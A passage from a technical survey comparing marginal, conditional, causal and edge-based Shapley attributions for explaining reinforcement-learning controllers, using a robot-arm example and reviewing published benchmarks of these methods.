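Psychological theories are less useful for choosing between the two causal versions. Heskes and colleagues cite one theory that people imagine several scenarios before they judge a cause, which favours averaging over all orders. They cite another that people mostly blame the root cause when events follow one another in time, which favours asymmetric values. They call for user studies but did not test any of the attributions on users themselves. Their reply is therefore an argument about what people probably want from an explanation, and there is no direct evidence yet that causal values provide it.

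The contrast between program and world is also less sharp for a controller than for a model that only predicts. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines when changing one input of a model, with the others held constant, reveals a direct cause in the world. Often it does not. For example, a model may predict more drownings when someone raises its input for ice cream sales, although ice cream sales do not cause drownings.

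They prove that a non-zero average change identifies a direct cause under four conditions: all relevant variables are observed, no input is an effect of the outcome, the model reproduces the true conditional probabilities, and the data contain exactly the independences that the causal diagram implies. Hidden causes can produce false positives. If a hidden direct cause has no cause or effect among the inputs, the method cannot support any causal reading.

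This interpretation holds for a predictive model only if the model matches some mechanism outside itself. A policy needs no such match because it is the mechanism that produces the action. If someone overwrites the distance reading of a running arm, the arm moves differently. For a controller, Janzing's question is therefore also about the world, but only about the last step, from sensor reading to action. Heskes and colleagues want to include the earlier steps.

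### Impossible states

Marginal sampling also has the more practical problem that it can create impossible combinations of inputs. For a robot arm, it can pair joint angles with a gripper position that violates forward kinematics, the equations that give the gripper's position from the joint angles.

Consider a simplified arm that moves in a vertical plane. It has three links of lengths l₁, l₂ and l₃, and each joint angle is measured from the direction of the link before it. The gripper is at

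- x = l₁ cos q₁ + l₂ cos(q₁ + q₂) + l₃ cos(q₁ + q₂ + q₃)
- z = l₁ sin q₁ + l₂ sin(q₁ + q₂) + l₃ sin(q₁ + q₂ + q₃)

The base of the lever is at (x_L, z_L), so the distances are d_x = x_L − x and d_z = z_L − z. If the base doesn't move, the three angles determine both distances, and every real state satisfies x + d_x = x_L and z + d_z = z_L.

Let each link be 0.10 m long and put the lever's base at (0.35, 0). The table shows two real poses, followed by the row that marginal sampling creates when the angles are known from pose A and the distances come from pose B:

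| | q₁, q₂, q₃ | Gripper position from the angles (m) | d_x, d_z (m) | Implied lever position (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose A | 0°, 0°, 0° | (0.30, 0) | 0.05, 0 | (0.35, 0) |
| Pose B | 90°, −90°, 0° | (0.20, 0.10) | 0.15, −0.10 | (0.35, 0) |
| Mixed | 0°, 0°, 0° | (0.30, 0) | 0.15, −0.10 | (0.45, −0.10) |

The mixed row describes a fully extended arm and a lever 10 cm further out and 10 cm lower than the real one. Replacing a single angle can put the implied lever even further from the real one. If only the shoulder angle q₁ comes from pose A and everything else comes from pose B, the implied lever is at (0.25, −0.30), 30 cm too low.

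Marginal sampling usually produces such mixtures. For the controller of Remman and colleagues, it takes the three joint angles and two distances from the same pose only when all five are known or all five are unknown. This holds for 16 of the 256 subsets, so the other 240 combine values from two poses.

Rozenfeld regards this as a practical problem, caused by sparse data or by models that extrapolate badly, and thinks users can often remedy it at least partly. A longer log would not help with the arm, however, because normal operation never produces a mixed row. One would have to train the network on deliberately inconsistent inputs, which would produce a different network.

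Other researchers take the problem as a reason to use conditional values. Sarpong and Commey report that Kjersti Aas, Martin Jullum and Anders Løland argued for conditional values in risk management, where they found that marginal values could be implausibly large for strongly correlated features. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), how serious the problem is depends on the user's purpose. Extrapolation is a real problem for someone who wants to know which features carry information about the prediction in data like those recorded. Many users encounter it without choosing marginal sampling, because recent releases of TreeSHAP sample marginally by default.

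In a controller, though, the one realistic source of impossible states is a broken sensor. A joint encoder that sticks at an old angle sends the network the same kind of input that marginal sampling creates. How the network responds to such input matters to an engineer who worries about sensor faults, but not to one who wants to understand a healthy arm.

### Setting a distance without moving a joint

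Causal sampling removes only some of the impossible states. If angles come before distances in the causal ordering, it fits missing distances to the known angles but does not fit missing angles to a known distance. The inputs are therefore inconsistent whenever at least one distance is known and at least one joint angle is missing. Causal sampling produces inconsistent inputs for 168 of the 256 subsets, compared with 240 for marginal sampling.

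Urbaniak and colleagues give a case in which the mismatch leaves the causal values undefined. A model of a bank's loan decisions has three inputs: the applicant's gender, whether their credit is good, and whether they failed a credit check. Nobody with good credit fails the check, so the model has no defined output for that combination. For an applicant who failed, setting "failed" by intervention leaves credit distributed as it is in the population, where half of the applicants have good credit. Two of the eight subsets of inputs therefore have undefined values, and so the Shapley values computed from them are also undefined. Marginal sampling fails on the same two subsets, and on two more if it draws each missing input separately, as in their calculation. Conditional sampling avoids the problem because observing a failed check implies bad credit.

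For the arm, it is hard to say what setting the distance could mean. Sliding the lever would change the distance without moving the joints, but if the lever is fixed, no physical action can do this. The distance is then another description of the arm's pose.

Causality researchers have run into the same difficulty elsewhere. In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) discuss low-density, high-density and total cholesterol. The first two add up to the third by definition, but a standard causal model lets one set all three independently. They extend the models with constraints on which settings are permitted. To make the extension useful, they also have to define a new kind of intervention that disconnects a variable from its causal equation.

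Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022), in *Phenomenological Causality*, describe a robot-like device, a box of arms and hinges moved by knobs on the outside. Geometry links the angles and positions inside, so nobody can change them independently, and whether a knob intervenes on only one variable depends on the variables chosen to describe the mechanism. Opening the box does not necessarily resolve this. One way out, which they call cheap, is to treat only the knobs as settable, which for a robot would be the motor commands. They point out that this gives up on a causal account of what happens inside.

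They also mention that an undirected link can represent such a constraint in a causal chain graph. Angles and distances would then form one group with mutual influence. If the fitted distribution captures the geometry, the missing angles would always fit the known distances, so the impossible states would disappear. But if all the features are in such a group, causal values equal conditional ones, and the unused input in Janzing's example again receives credit.

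An exact link has a further consequence. Suppose that in the two-input arm the standardized distance always equals the standardized angle, d = q. The four policies below then choose the same action in every state that can occur, and no training run or log of normal operation could tell them apart. These are their attributions for (q, d) at q = d = 1, where the action is 1.5 and the average action is 0. The causal columns assume that q affects d:

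| Policy | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5q | (1.5, 0) | (0.75, 0.75) | (1.5, 0) | (1.5, 0) |
| 1.5d | (0, 1.5) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) | (1.5, 0) |
| −0.5q + 2d | (−0.5, 2) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.5, 1) | (1.5, 0) |
| −10q + 11.5d | (−10, 11.5) | (0.75, 0.75) | (−4.25, 5.75) | (1.5, 0) |

The last row shows the implausibly large values that worried Aas and her co-authors. Symmetric causal values are less extreme but still depend on what the network would do in states that never arise. Conditional and asymmetric causal values are the same for all four policies, so they cannot show which of the two inputs a network reads.

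### Credit against the direction of causation

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* criticizes symmetric causal values for a different problem, which it calls causal reversal. Half of the orderings set an effect before its cause. In those orderings, the effect gets credit for its whole value, including the part that comes from the cause.

The same paper also makes this charge against conditional values. There it is literally true, because conditional values credit the distance for the information it carries about the angle. Causal values do not do this, so the charge applies to them only in that they can credit an effect for what it inherited from its cause. In the arm from the derivation, the distance of 0.8 adds 1.6 when it comes first, although an angle of 1 would by itself lead one to expect 0.5 of that distance.

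Urbaniak and colleagues object to crediting features that have no causal influence on the target. This problem can arise when a model predicts a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms. It does not arise for a policy at any one instant, because the policy's inputs always come before its action.

The proposed remedy, DAG-SHAP, first divides the output among the arrows of the causal diagram, then gives each feature the sum over its outgoing arrows. The arm's diagram has three arrows: angle to distance, angle to action, and distance to action. Setting an arrow fixes the value that passes along it and leaves the other arrows alone. An arrow into a feature must be set before the arrows out of it, which leaves three possible orders for the arm.

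In the paper's example, X₁ is uniform between 0 and 1, X₂ is X₁ plus a second uniform variable, and the output is max(X₁, X₂). At (1, 2), the symmetric causal values are 0.75 for X₁ and 1.25 for X₂, and the edge values are 1.5 and 0.5. The paper treats the edge values as correct on the ground that X₁ deserves the larger share. But the calculation uses an output of 0 when no variable is set and averages over the distribution everywhere else. The average output is 1, and starting from it gives symmetric causal values of 0.25 and 0.75 and edge values of 0.5 each. Equal shares make sense because X₁ and the independent part of X₂ each exceed their average by 0.5. The criticism still holds after this correction, but the edge values no longer give X₁ the larger share.

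For the arm's linear policy, edge values are 0.5 for the angle and 0.6 for the distance, the same as the asymmetric causal values. The two methods differ when the policy combines its inputs non-additively. With the policy a = qd and the same state, the action exceeds its average by 0.3. Asymmetric causal values assign all of this to the distance. Edge values assign 0.1 to the angle, because in one of the three orders the angle's direct arrow to the action is set last, after the distance is set.

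Edge intervention requires the user to specify every arrow, whereas causal values require only an ordering of groups. It also creates its own impossible states. For example, setting the arrow from angle to distance but not the arrow from angle to action gives the network one angle and a distance that belongs to another.

### What each method answers

Rozenfeld cites an earlier proposal to choose by purpose: marginal values for being "true to the model", conditional values for being "true to the data". He rejects the second option himself, on the ground that conditional values treat every correlation as a causal link. That is a good objection if the user wants causes. It has no force if the user only wants to know what a reading reveals about the coming action. For an arm, the questions are:

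| Value | Question |
|---|---|
| Marginal | How much does this number, once it reaches the network, move the action away from its average? |
| Conditional | How much does learning this reading change the action that an observer would expect? |
| Causal | How much does putting this part of the system into its present state move the action, averaged over which other parts are already in place? |
| Asymmetric causal | How much does this reading move the action beyond what its causes already led one to expect? |
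| Edge-based | The same as for asymmetric causal values, except that a cause's direct use by the network may also be counted after its effects are in place. |

Causal values fit neither of the two labels. They depend on how the network responds to inputs that may never appear in the log, and on a causal diagram that neither the network nor the log can provide. A user who reports them therefore also has to justify the diagram. For linked angles and distances, this includes explaining what it would mean to set one independently of the other.

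## What changes when the model being explained acts on its surroundings

Unlike a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the weather, a controller changes its own future inputs, because each action alters the state from which it chooses the next one. The controller's background data therefore reflect the policy's decisions as well as the physics of the machine. An attribution for a single state also omits the inputs' later effects through the action.

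### The arm over two time steps

Both effects appear if the lever of the two-input arm moves. Let ℓ be the lever's displacement from its usual position, with mean 0 and variance 1. On average, 80% of this displacement remains at the next time step. The distance from gripper to lever is d = 0.5q + ℓ, so turning the joint by one unit still adds 0.5 to the distance. The policy is now a = −0.5q − d, and the next joint angle is q + a.

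At every step, the causal graph has arrows from the angle and the lever position to the distance, and from the angle and the distance to the action. Between steps, arrows run from the angle and the action to the next angle, and from the lever position to the next lever position. If the arm pushes the lever, there are also arrows from the action to the next lever position and from there to the reward.

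If someone turns the joint by one unit, the change spreads along three routes:

- Straight to the action: the larger angle lowers the action by 0.5.
- Through another feature of the same state: the distance grows by 0.5, which lowers the action by another 0.5.
- Through the action to later states: the action is 1.0 lower in total, which turns the joint back to where it would have been anyway. The next angle, distance and action are the same as if nobody had touched the arm.

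A causal ordering that puts the angle before the distance accounts for the first two routes, but it cannot account for the third because it includes only the features of one state and the Shapley values divide only the present action. An operator cannot tell from the angle's share of that action that the arm is correcting a disturbance, or that the disturbance will be gone one step later.

*Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that includes all three routes and does not use Shapley values. One of its examples is a policy that decides how much water to give a crop. Humidity affects the amount directly and also through the crop's weight, and today's humidity affects tomorrow's watering. The method changes a feature by a small amount, follows the change through the causal graph with all random influences held fixed, and divides the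 size of the resulting change in the action by the size of the original change. For the arm's angle, this gives 1.0, the sum of the effects through the first two routes. The scores don't have to add up to the action, so an indirect effect counts in full. The user has to supply the arrows of the graph, and the method learns the strength of each from recorded runs.

The third route also turns the relation between angle and distance into a loop. If someone slides the lever outward by one unit, the distance grows by one unit, and the policy responds by lowering the next angle by one unit. So the angle affects the distance immediately, and the distance affects the angle one step later. Only the first effect is visible in a single state, so the angle looks like a one-way cause of the distance. Declaring that the two influence each other would not fix this, because the distance affects the angle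 only through the action that the attribution is supposed to explain.

### Background data that the policy produces

Under this policy, the next angle q + a equals −ℓ, the negative of the lever's current displacement. When the logged angle is 1, the lever was therefore at −1 one step earlier and is now at −0.8 on average, so the average distance is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. In the log, larger angles go with smaller distances, even though turning the joint to a larger angle increases the distance.

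Take the state q = 1 and d = 0.8, where the action is −1.3 and the average action is 0:

| Shapley value | Angle q | Distance d |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −0.50 | −0.80 |
| Conditional | −0.48 | −0.82 |
| Causal, with the effect of q on d estimated from the log | −0.35 | −0.95 |
| Causal, with the effect of q on d taken from the arm's geometry | −0.75 | −0.55 |

The third row shows the result of the usual procedure for causal values, which here puts the angle before the distance and estimates the average distance at each angle from the log. That order is correct for a single instant. However, the resulting values are further from the true causal values in the last row than the marginal values are, and the angle's indirect part has the wrong sign (+0.15 instead of −0.25).

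The error comes from the lever's earlier position, which affects the present angle through the previous action and affects the present distance because the lever moves slowly. The theorem of Heskes and colleagues does not allow for a hidden cause that acts on features in two different groups. In the log of a feedback controller, the previous state is such a cause for almost every pair of features.

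An engineer can avoid the error by calculating the distance from the arm's geometry, or by using a log in which the joint moved at random, independently of the lever. With such a log, the angle's attribution is −0.75 for the same network in the same state. Adding the previous state to the features would not help here, because the earlier lever position determines the angle exactly, so the original log would never contain two different angles for the same earlier position. If the base of the lever is fixed, geometry alone links the angles to the distances, and the problem disappears for those features. It remains for links that only the policy creates, such as the one between gripper opening and distance, or between the lever's desired angle and the joint angles.

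Retraining also changes the log, so it can change the attributions even in states where the new policy acts exactly like the old one. This applies to marginal values too, because they also compare the present state with a background of states from the log. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows that, for a model that adds up its inputs, SHAP values computed against a background of zeros differ drastically from those computed against 100 points drawn evenly between 0 and 10. Each input's attribution here is its value minus its background average, so the second background lowers every attribution by about 5.

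*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) reports an extreme case from the video game Ms. Pac-Man. The study trained agents with three learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, and reduced the screen to 16 features. The A2C agent chose the same action throughout its recorded games, and its attributions were close to zero. Shapley values divide the difference between an agent's action and its average action among the features, and that difference is zero when the action never changes. One of the other agents could choose the same action in some state and still receive a very different explanation.

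A retrained policy may also act identically in every state it can reach. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained several networks to imitate the same expert, starting each from different random weights. They then used a verification program to find every state each network could reach and the probabilities of moving between those states, and kept the networks for which both were identical. The feature rankings still differed among some of those networks.

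Their rankings came from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each input changes slightly, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the Shapley values would have differed. As with the four arm policies compared earlier, the networks would have had identical conditional values but could have had different marginal and causal ones.

### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

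With a controller, one can also ask for an explanation of something other than the action. Beechey and colleagues call their framework SVERL, short for "Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning", and distinguish three things to explain. Behaviour is the action, or its probability. The outcome is the expected return, which is the total reward the agent can expect from this state onward. A prediction is an estimate of that return, made by the agent or by an observer. Each has its own value function:

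- behaviour: v(S) is the conditional average of the action's probability;
- outcome: v(S) is the return the agent would actually get from the present state if it chose its action there from the features in S alone, and acted normally in every other state;
- prediction: v(S) is the conditional average of the predicted return.

Both averages use the steady-state distribution, the long-run frequency of each state under the policy. The outcome also depends on this distribution, because the behaviour average determines how the agent acts on partial information.

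The vehicle that turns right at the 10-mile sign and left at the 2-mile sign shows how the three differ. Each turn costs 1 point and reaching the destination earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first sign and 9 from the second. The vehicle is at each sign half of the time. In every row of the table, direction and distance receive equal shares:

| Sign | What is explained | Value with nothing known | Value with either or both features known | Share of each feature |
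|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | Probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Right, 10 miles | Outcome | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Right, 10 miles | Prediction | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | Probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | Outcome | 4 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Left, 2 miles | Prediction | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 |

At the first sign, both routes are equally long, so a vehicle that cannot read the sign loses nothing. At the second, the correct turn gives a return of 9, and a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map with a return of −1. Choosing at random gives 4 on average, so reading the sign adds 5. For the predictions, by contrast, an observer who knows nothing expects a return of 8.5, and either feature of the first sign is enough to show the observer that the vehicle is still far away.

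An agent's predicted return can give no information about what the agent needs to know. In noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent, an agent that also plays perfectly always draws. Every state has the same predicted return, so every square has a share of zero in the prediction. But when the opponent threatens to complete a line, the two squares that form the threat have the largest shares in the outcome, because an agent that could not see them might fail to block. Beechey and colleagues point out that several earlier studies applied SHAP to an agent's return estimates. Those attributions explain the agent's predictions, so it is a mistake to read them as explanations of its behaviour.

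Outcome values include part of the third route in the arm's graph, because they account for how a changed action affects later states and rewards, but they leave out the physical effect of one feature on another. The vehicle stays at the same junction in front of the same sign, and only its information about the sign changes. For the arm, an outcome value would measure how much having the angle reading contributes to the policy's return, rather than how the return changes if someone turns the joint.

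Averaging a feature's Shapley values over many states can hide its influence. Beechey and colleagues prove that a feature's behaviour values average to exactly zero over the policy's steady-state distribution, because they measure departures from the average over those same states. The same is true of prediction values. Qian and colleagues average the absolute values instead, which shows how large a feature's shares tend to be but not their direction.

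### Why SVERL mainly uses conditional values

In their earlier conference paper, *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), the same three researchers say that applications of SHAP to policies had implicitly assumed independent features. This does not fit the causal values of Remman and colleagues, whose work they include among these applications. They object to marginal sampling for the familiar reason that it can produce impossible states, where they consider the policy's outputs uninterpretable.

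They also argue in favour of conditional values. Suppose we want a policy that sees only the features in S but imitates the original policy as closely as possible. If we measure closeness by the average squared difference in the probability of an action, the best imitation is the conditional average. The difference between this imitation and the original then measures how much the missing features are needed to reproduce the original behaviour.

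The main advantage of marginal values is that they guarantee a zero for unused inputs. Beechey and colleagues doubt that this guarantee matters much in practice, because trained networks tend to use every input to some degree. That is a reasonable point about exact zeros, but an engineer may still want to tell a heavily used input from one that the network barely uses, and conditional values fail to do this in the road-sign example.

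Suppose the vehicle looks only at the arrow. Its log is the same as before, so conditional values still assign 0.25 to the distance. Marginal values assign it zero. Causal values do too, because the two entries are correlated only through the junction where the sign stands, and repainting one would not change the other. The 0.25 measures only the information the distance gives about the vehicle's action, and Beechey and colleagues warn that their values do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning.

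### Estimating the values with neural networks

SVERL's exact values require an average over all states for each subset of features. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace this calculation with a method called FastSVERL, which trains two further networks alongside the policy. For behaviour, it works as follows:

1. The first network receives a state in which an impossible value hides some of the features, and learns to predict the probability that the policy assigns to an action when it sees the whole state. Many states look the same once features are hidden, so the best it can do is predict their average. This is the conditional value v(S).
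2. The second network receives a complete state and an action, and returns the Shapley values of all features at once. It learns from a weighted squared error with the same weights on subsets as KernelSHAP.
3. If the returned values do not add up to the required total, the method spreads the difference equally over the features.

Explaining the outcome requires a third network, which estimates the return of an agent that cannot see some features in one state but sees all of them in every other state.

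Beechey and Şimşek checked their estimates against exact values, which they could calculate for a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour averages, the outcome averages and the Shapley values of outcomes. Errors in the earlier networks made the later ones less accurate. In a separate series of grid worlds, the amount of training needed grew with the number of states but hardly with the number of features.

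They also trained the networks on much larger versions of Mastermind, with 24 to 36 features and, in the largest, at least 280 billion states. Each network took roughly 0.7 to 1.3 million updates to train, and the largest version needed no more than the smallest. Training therefore converges at that scale, but the accuracy of the resulting values is unconfirmed because nobody can compute the exact ones for comparison.

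Two of their experiments concern background data that no longer match the policy. In the first, they trained the network for v(S) on states that the agent had visited while it was still learning. Weighting each recorded action by how much more or less likely the final policy was to choose it than the earlier policy was reduced the error, though fresh data from the final policy gave better results. This correction suits conditional values, which are supposed to reflect how the policy usually acts. It would make the arm's causal values less accurate, because the log in which the joint moved at random was better for estimating those.

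In the second experiment, the explanation networks were trained while the policy was still changing. With one or two explanation updates for each policy update, the error rose sharply whenever the policy improved quickly, but with 10 or 50 it stayed fairly low. An attribution model trained for one version of a controller can therefore become inaccurate as the controller learns.

The method is not yet ready for an arm with continuous joint angles. The experiments all use discrete actions, and Beechey and Şimşek say that estimating the steady-state distribution in continuous state spaces remains difficult. The method would also need a different first network to produce causal values, because hiding features in recorded states trains the network on which feature values tend to occur together in the log. The second network could stay the same, since its training works with any v(S).

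### Dividing the outcome among actions

The third route leads from an action to its later consequences, and Shapley values can also assign credit for these. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) treats the successive actions of one recorded run as the players and the run's total reward as the payoff. The aim is to help agents learn by crediting each action with the reward it actually caused. The method does not identify which sensor readings led to an action.

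To measure what a set of actions contributed, the method replays the recorded run with those actions replaced by choices from a baseline policy. The replay reuses the recorded chance events as long as it matches the original run, and draws new ones where it diverges. The set's contribution is the recorded reward minus the average reward of the replays. This calculation is counterfactual because it estimates what would have happened in this particular run rather than what happens on average.

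Their main example separates skill from luck. The agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the final action earns 1 point if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. On the luck branch, a coin toss decides the reward soon after the first action, and later actions make no difference. Consider a successful run on the skill branch, with a baseline policy that chooses between two actions at random and no discount for later rewards. The values are:

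| Actions replaced | Average reward in the replays | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 |
| First | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Final | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First and final | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first action has a Shapley value of 0.125, the final action has a value of 0.375, and the actions in between have a value of zero. On the luck branch, the final action also has a value of zero, even if the coin toss came out well.

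Li and colleagues proved that replacing the original rewards with these credits leaves the best policy unchanged. They then compared agents trained on the credits with agents trained by other methods. In the skill-and-luck task with 100 steps, several rival methods did as well or better when the rewards had no noise, but the new method beat them all when the noise was moderate. In a second task, the agent had to make a series of correct choices to earn the larger reward, but could take a smaller one for giving up at any step. Every run started with one example of success. Only the new method, combined with a scheme for replaying important stretches of past runs, still worked when the series was longer than 10 steps. It needed fewer runs than its rivals, but it didn't need less simulation overall because it used 16 replays for each run.

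The credits depend on the baseline policy, much as a feature's share depends on the background data. Li and colleagues calculated them for a 13-step run in which an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal. With a random baseline, nearly all the steps before the door opened received similar credit, since they were all needed to reach the goal. With a baseline that walks towards the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door received almost no credit. It went to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the baseline would not have made.

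## Tests in which the right answer is known

Researchers cannot measure the correct attribution for a trained network, so they test methods on cases simple enough to calculate what each feature's share should be. They must first define a correct share. Published tests use different definitions, and a method tends to do best when the definition matches what the method is designed to calculate.

### Direct effects as the standard

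Janzing and colleagues compare marginal and conditional Shapley values on linear models. If feature i has coefficient αᵢ, the output differs from its average by the sum of the terms αᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]). They take each term as that feature's correct share of the difference.

Their first test uses three Gaussian features. In each of 1,000 runs they drew a new covariance matrix, new coefficients and a new state to explain, but kept one coefficient at zero. The second test has ten features, three of them unused. The third uses 10,299 recordings from smartphone motion sensors, each with 561 features. In each of 1,000 runs they picked four features at random and fitted a linear model that predicts one from the other three.

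Marginal values came closer to the standard in all three tests. The paper shows the errors as histograms and gives no averages.

This result follows from how the test defines the right answer. In a linear model, the marginal value of feature i is αᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), however strongly the features correlate, so the only possible error comes from estimating the mean. With 1,000 background samples, that error is typically about 3% of the feature's standard deviation, multiplied by its coefficient. The error is zero for a feature the model doesn't use, and Janzing and colleagues note that the most precise marginal results come mainly from such features.

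The standard counts only direct effects, because a coefficient gives the change in output when one input changes and the others are held fixed. For the two-input arm, the correct share of the joint angle would be −0.5, its marginal value. The causal value of 0 would count as an error of 0.5, although the difference comes from the joint's real effect on the distance.

When features correlate, conditional values miss this standard by definition. In the Gaussian tests, the conditional distribution has an exact formula, so estimation error can explain little of the gap. It may explain more in the sensor test, which estimated the conditional average by weighting recorded rows by their closeness to the known values. The histogram doesn't separate errors in that estimate from the difference in definition.

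### Total effects as the standard

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the opposite standard. The standard is how much the output changes if someone sets a feature to its present value instead of a baseline value and lets the change spread to the features it affects. Other root features (those with no causes of their own) stay at their present values.

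For the arm, with a baseline of 0 for both inputs, this standard gives 0.5 for the angle and 1.6 for the distance. Together these exceed the action, so no attribution that satisfies efficiency can match both:

| Method | Angle | Distance | Error for angle | Error for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | −0.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Causal | 0 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
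| Asymmetric causal | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |

All four methods have a total error of 1.0, and which one appears best depends on which input one checks. Michiels and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing only how each method ranks the features, using Spearman's rank correlation.

The proposed method is a causal variant of integrated gradients, which moves all inputs in a straight line from the baseline to their present values and adds up each input's effect on the output along the way. The causal variant also credits an input with the changes it causes in other inputs. For the arm, it gives 0.5 and 0.6, the same as the asymmetric causal values.

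The benchmark has 100 to 1,000 features and a linear model of the target, and the causal methods received the true equations that link the features. The new method ranked the root features almost perfectly, and causal Shapley values did nearly as well. Conditional values and ordinary integrated gradients did considerably worse. The new method was also the best at ranking the full set of features.

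For a linear model, ordinary integrated gradients returns the coefficient times the deviation from the baseline. If the baseline is the average state, this is exactly what Janzing and colleagues take as the correct answer. Integrated gradients was therefore certain to pass their test, but it did badly in this one.

The comparison favoured the new method because it credits a root feature with most of its downstream effect, as the standard does. Symmetric causal values credit the root with less, and Michiels and colleagues put them at a further disadvantage by giving them a smaller sampling budget as the number of features grew. The comparison did not include asymmetric causal values, which also favour root causes.

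In a further experiment by Michiels and colleagues, the best method depended on which standard they applied to the same data. They trained a network on 6,941 genes to recognise cells exposed to interferon-β, an immune signal. No complete causal graph exists for this case, so they used two approximate standards. Their method did best at ranking the regulatory genes that respond to the signal. Ordinary integrated gradients and DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, did better at ranking the genes whose activity differed most between exposed and unexposed cells.

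### A standard taken from a split graph

*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* tests its edge values on three small causal graphs. One has four synthetic features, another has six features from US census data, and the third has three features that predict wages. A neural network and a set of boosted decision trees were trained on each.

To obtain a standard, it splits a feature that has several outgoing arrows into copies, one per arrow. It calculates asymmetric causal values for the copies and adds them up for each original feature. The mean absolute errors against this standard were:

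| Data and model | Edge | Marginal | Conditional | Causal | Asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, network | 6.84 | 19.80 | 31.02 | 58.75 | 78.92 |
| Synthetic, trees | 4.21 | 21.30 | 32.15 | 33.98 | 94.09 |
| Census, network | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.63 |
| Census, trees | 0.40 | 0.59 | 1.59 | 0.52 | 2.11 |
| Wages, network | 0.08 | 0.27 | 2.44 | 0.52 | 1.76 |
| Wages, trees | 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.95 |

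Setting one copy of a feature amounts to setting one arrow, so the standard is the edge value calculated another way, and edge values unsurprisingly did best. Marginal values did better than symmetric causal values in three of the six rows, and on the wage data their order reverses when trees replace the network.

For the synthetic data, we can check whether the definitions account for these errors. X₁, X₂ and two noise terms, e₃ and e₄, are uniform between 0 and 10. The other features are X₃ = X₁ + X₂ + e₃ and X₄ = X₁ + X₂ + e₄, and the target is X₁X₃ + X₂X₄, which averages 167. For a model that reproduces this formula perfectly, each method's values can be calculated exactly and compared with the exact edge values:

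| Method | Exact mean difference from edge values | Reported error, network | Reported error, trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | about 21 | 19.80 | 21.30 |
| Causal | about 11 | 58.75 | 33.98 |
| Asymmetric causal | about 1.6 | 78.92 | 94.09 |

The asymmetric row is the easiest to check. The asymmetric value of X₃ is X₁(e₃ − 5) and its edge value is (1.25 + 0.75X₁)(e₃ − 5). The difference between them is 0.25(X₁ − 5)(e₃ − 5), and its absolute value averages 1.6.

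The reported marginal errors agree with the exact calculation. The causal and asymmetric errors are far too large, and asymmetric values should have ranked second instead of last. Sampling error, which the study measured by repeating its calculations, accounts for only about 2 of the 58.75 and 3 of the 78.92.

The remaining error must come from the fitted distributions or from the code. Unlike marginal values, causal and asymmetric values depend on an estimate of how each feature responds to its causes, which the study obtained from another neural network. But edge values also need such an estimate and performed well, so the fitted distributions may not explain all of the error. Either way, the low ranking of causal values on the synthetic data shows that an implementation can lose more accuracy than the choice of method was supposed to gain, but it is not evidence against the definition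 of causal values.

### A standard taken from a smaller model

The tests so far supply the causal graph. In *Causal SHAP*, Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead learn it from data with the PC algorithm. The algorithm first connects every pair of variables. It then deletes a connection if statistical tests find the pair independent once certain other variables are known, and finally works out the direction of some of the remaining connections.

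Their method next estimates the strength of each arrow. It then multiplies each feature's Shapley value by the feature's share of the total causal strength and rescales the results so that they add up to the output. Despite the name, these values differ from the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues, which the study did not test.

In the first synthetic dataset, smoking and stress raise both the risk of lung cancer and coffee consumption, but coffee has no effect on the risk. The algorithm recovered the correct graph. As the standard, Ng and colleagues used ordinary SHAP values from a model with only smoking and stress as inputs:

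| Method | Smoking | Stress | Coffee | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.22 | 0.25 | not included | |
| Causal SHAP | 5.35 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Independent SHAP | 3.95 | 0.10 | 1.82 | 0.90 |
| Asymmetric | 5.94 | 1.91 | −0.08 | 1.28 |
| KernelSHAP | 3.24 | 0.36 | 1.95 | 1.40 |
| Shapley Flow | 2.16 | 0.26 | 0 | 2.16 |
| Conditional | 2.01 | 1.88 | 1.98 | 2.54 |

The last column is recalculated from the shares of smoking and stress. The paper's figures under this label are sums of squared errors for every method except Shapley Flow, which assigns credit to the arrows of a graph.

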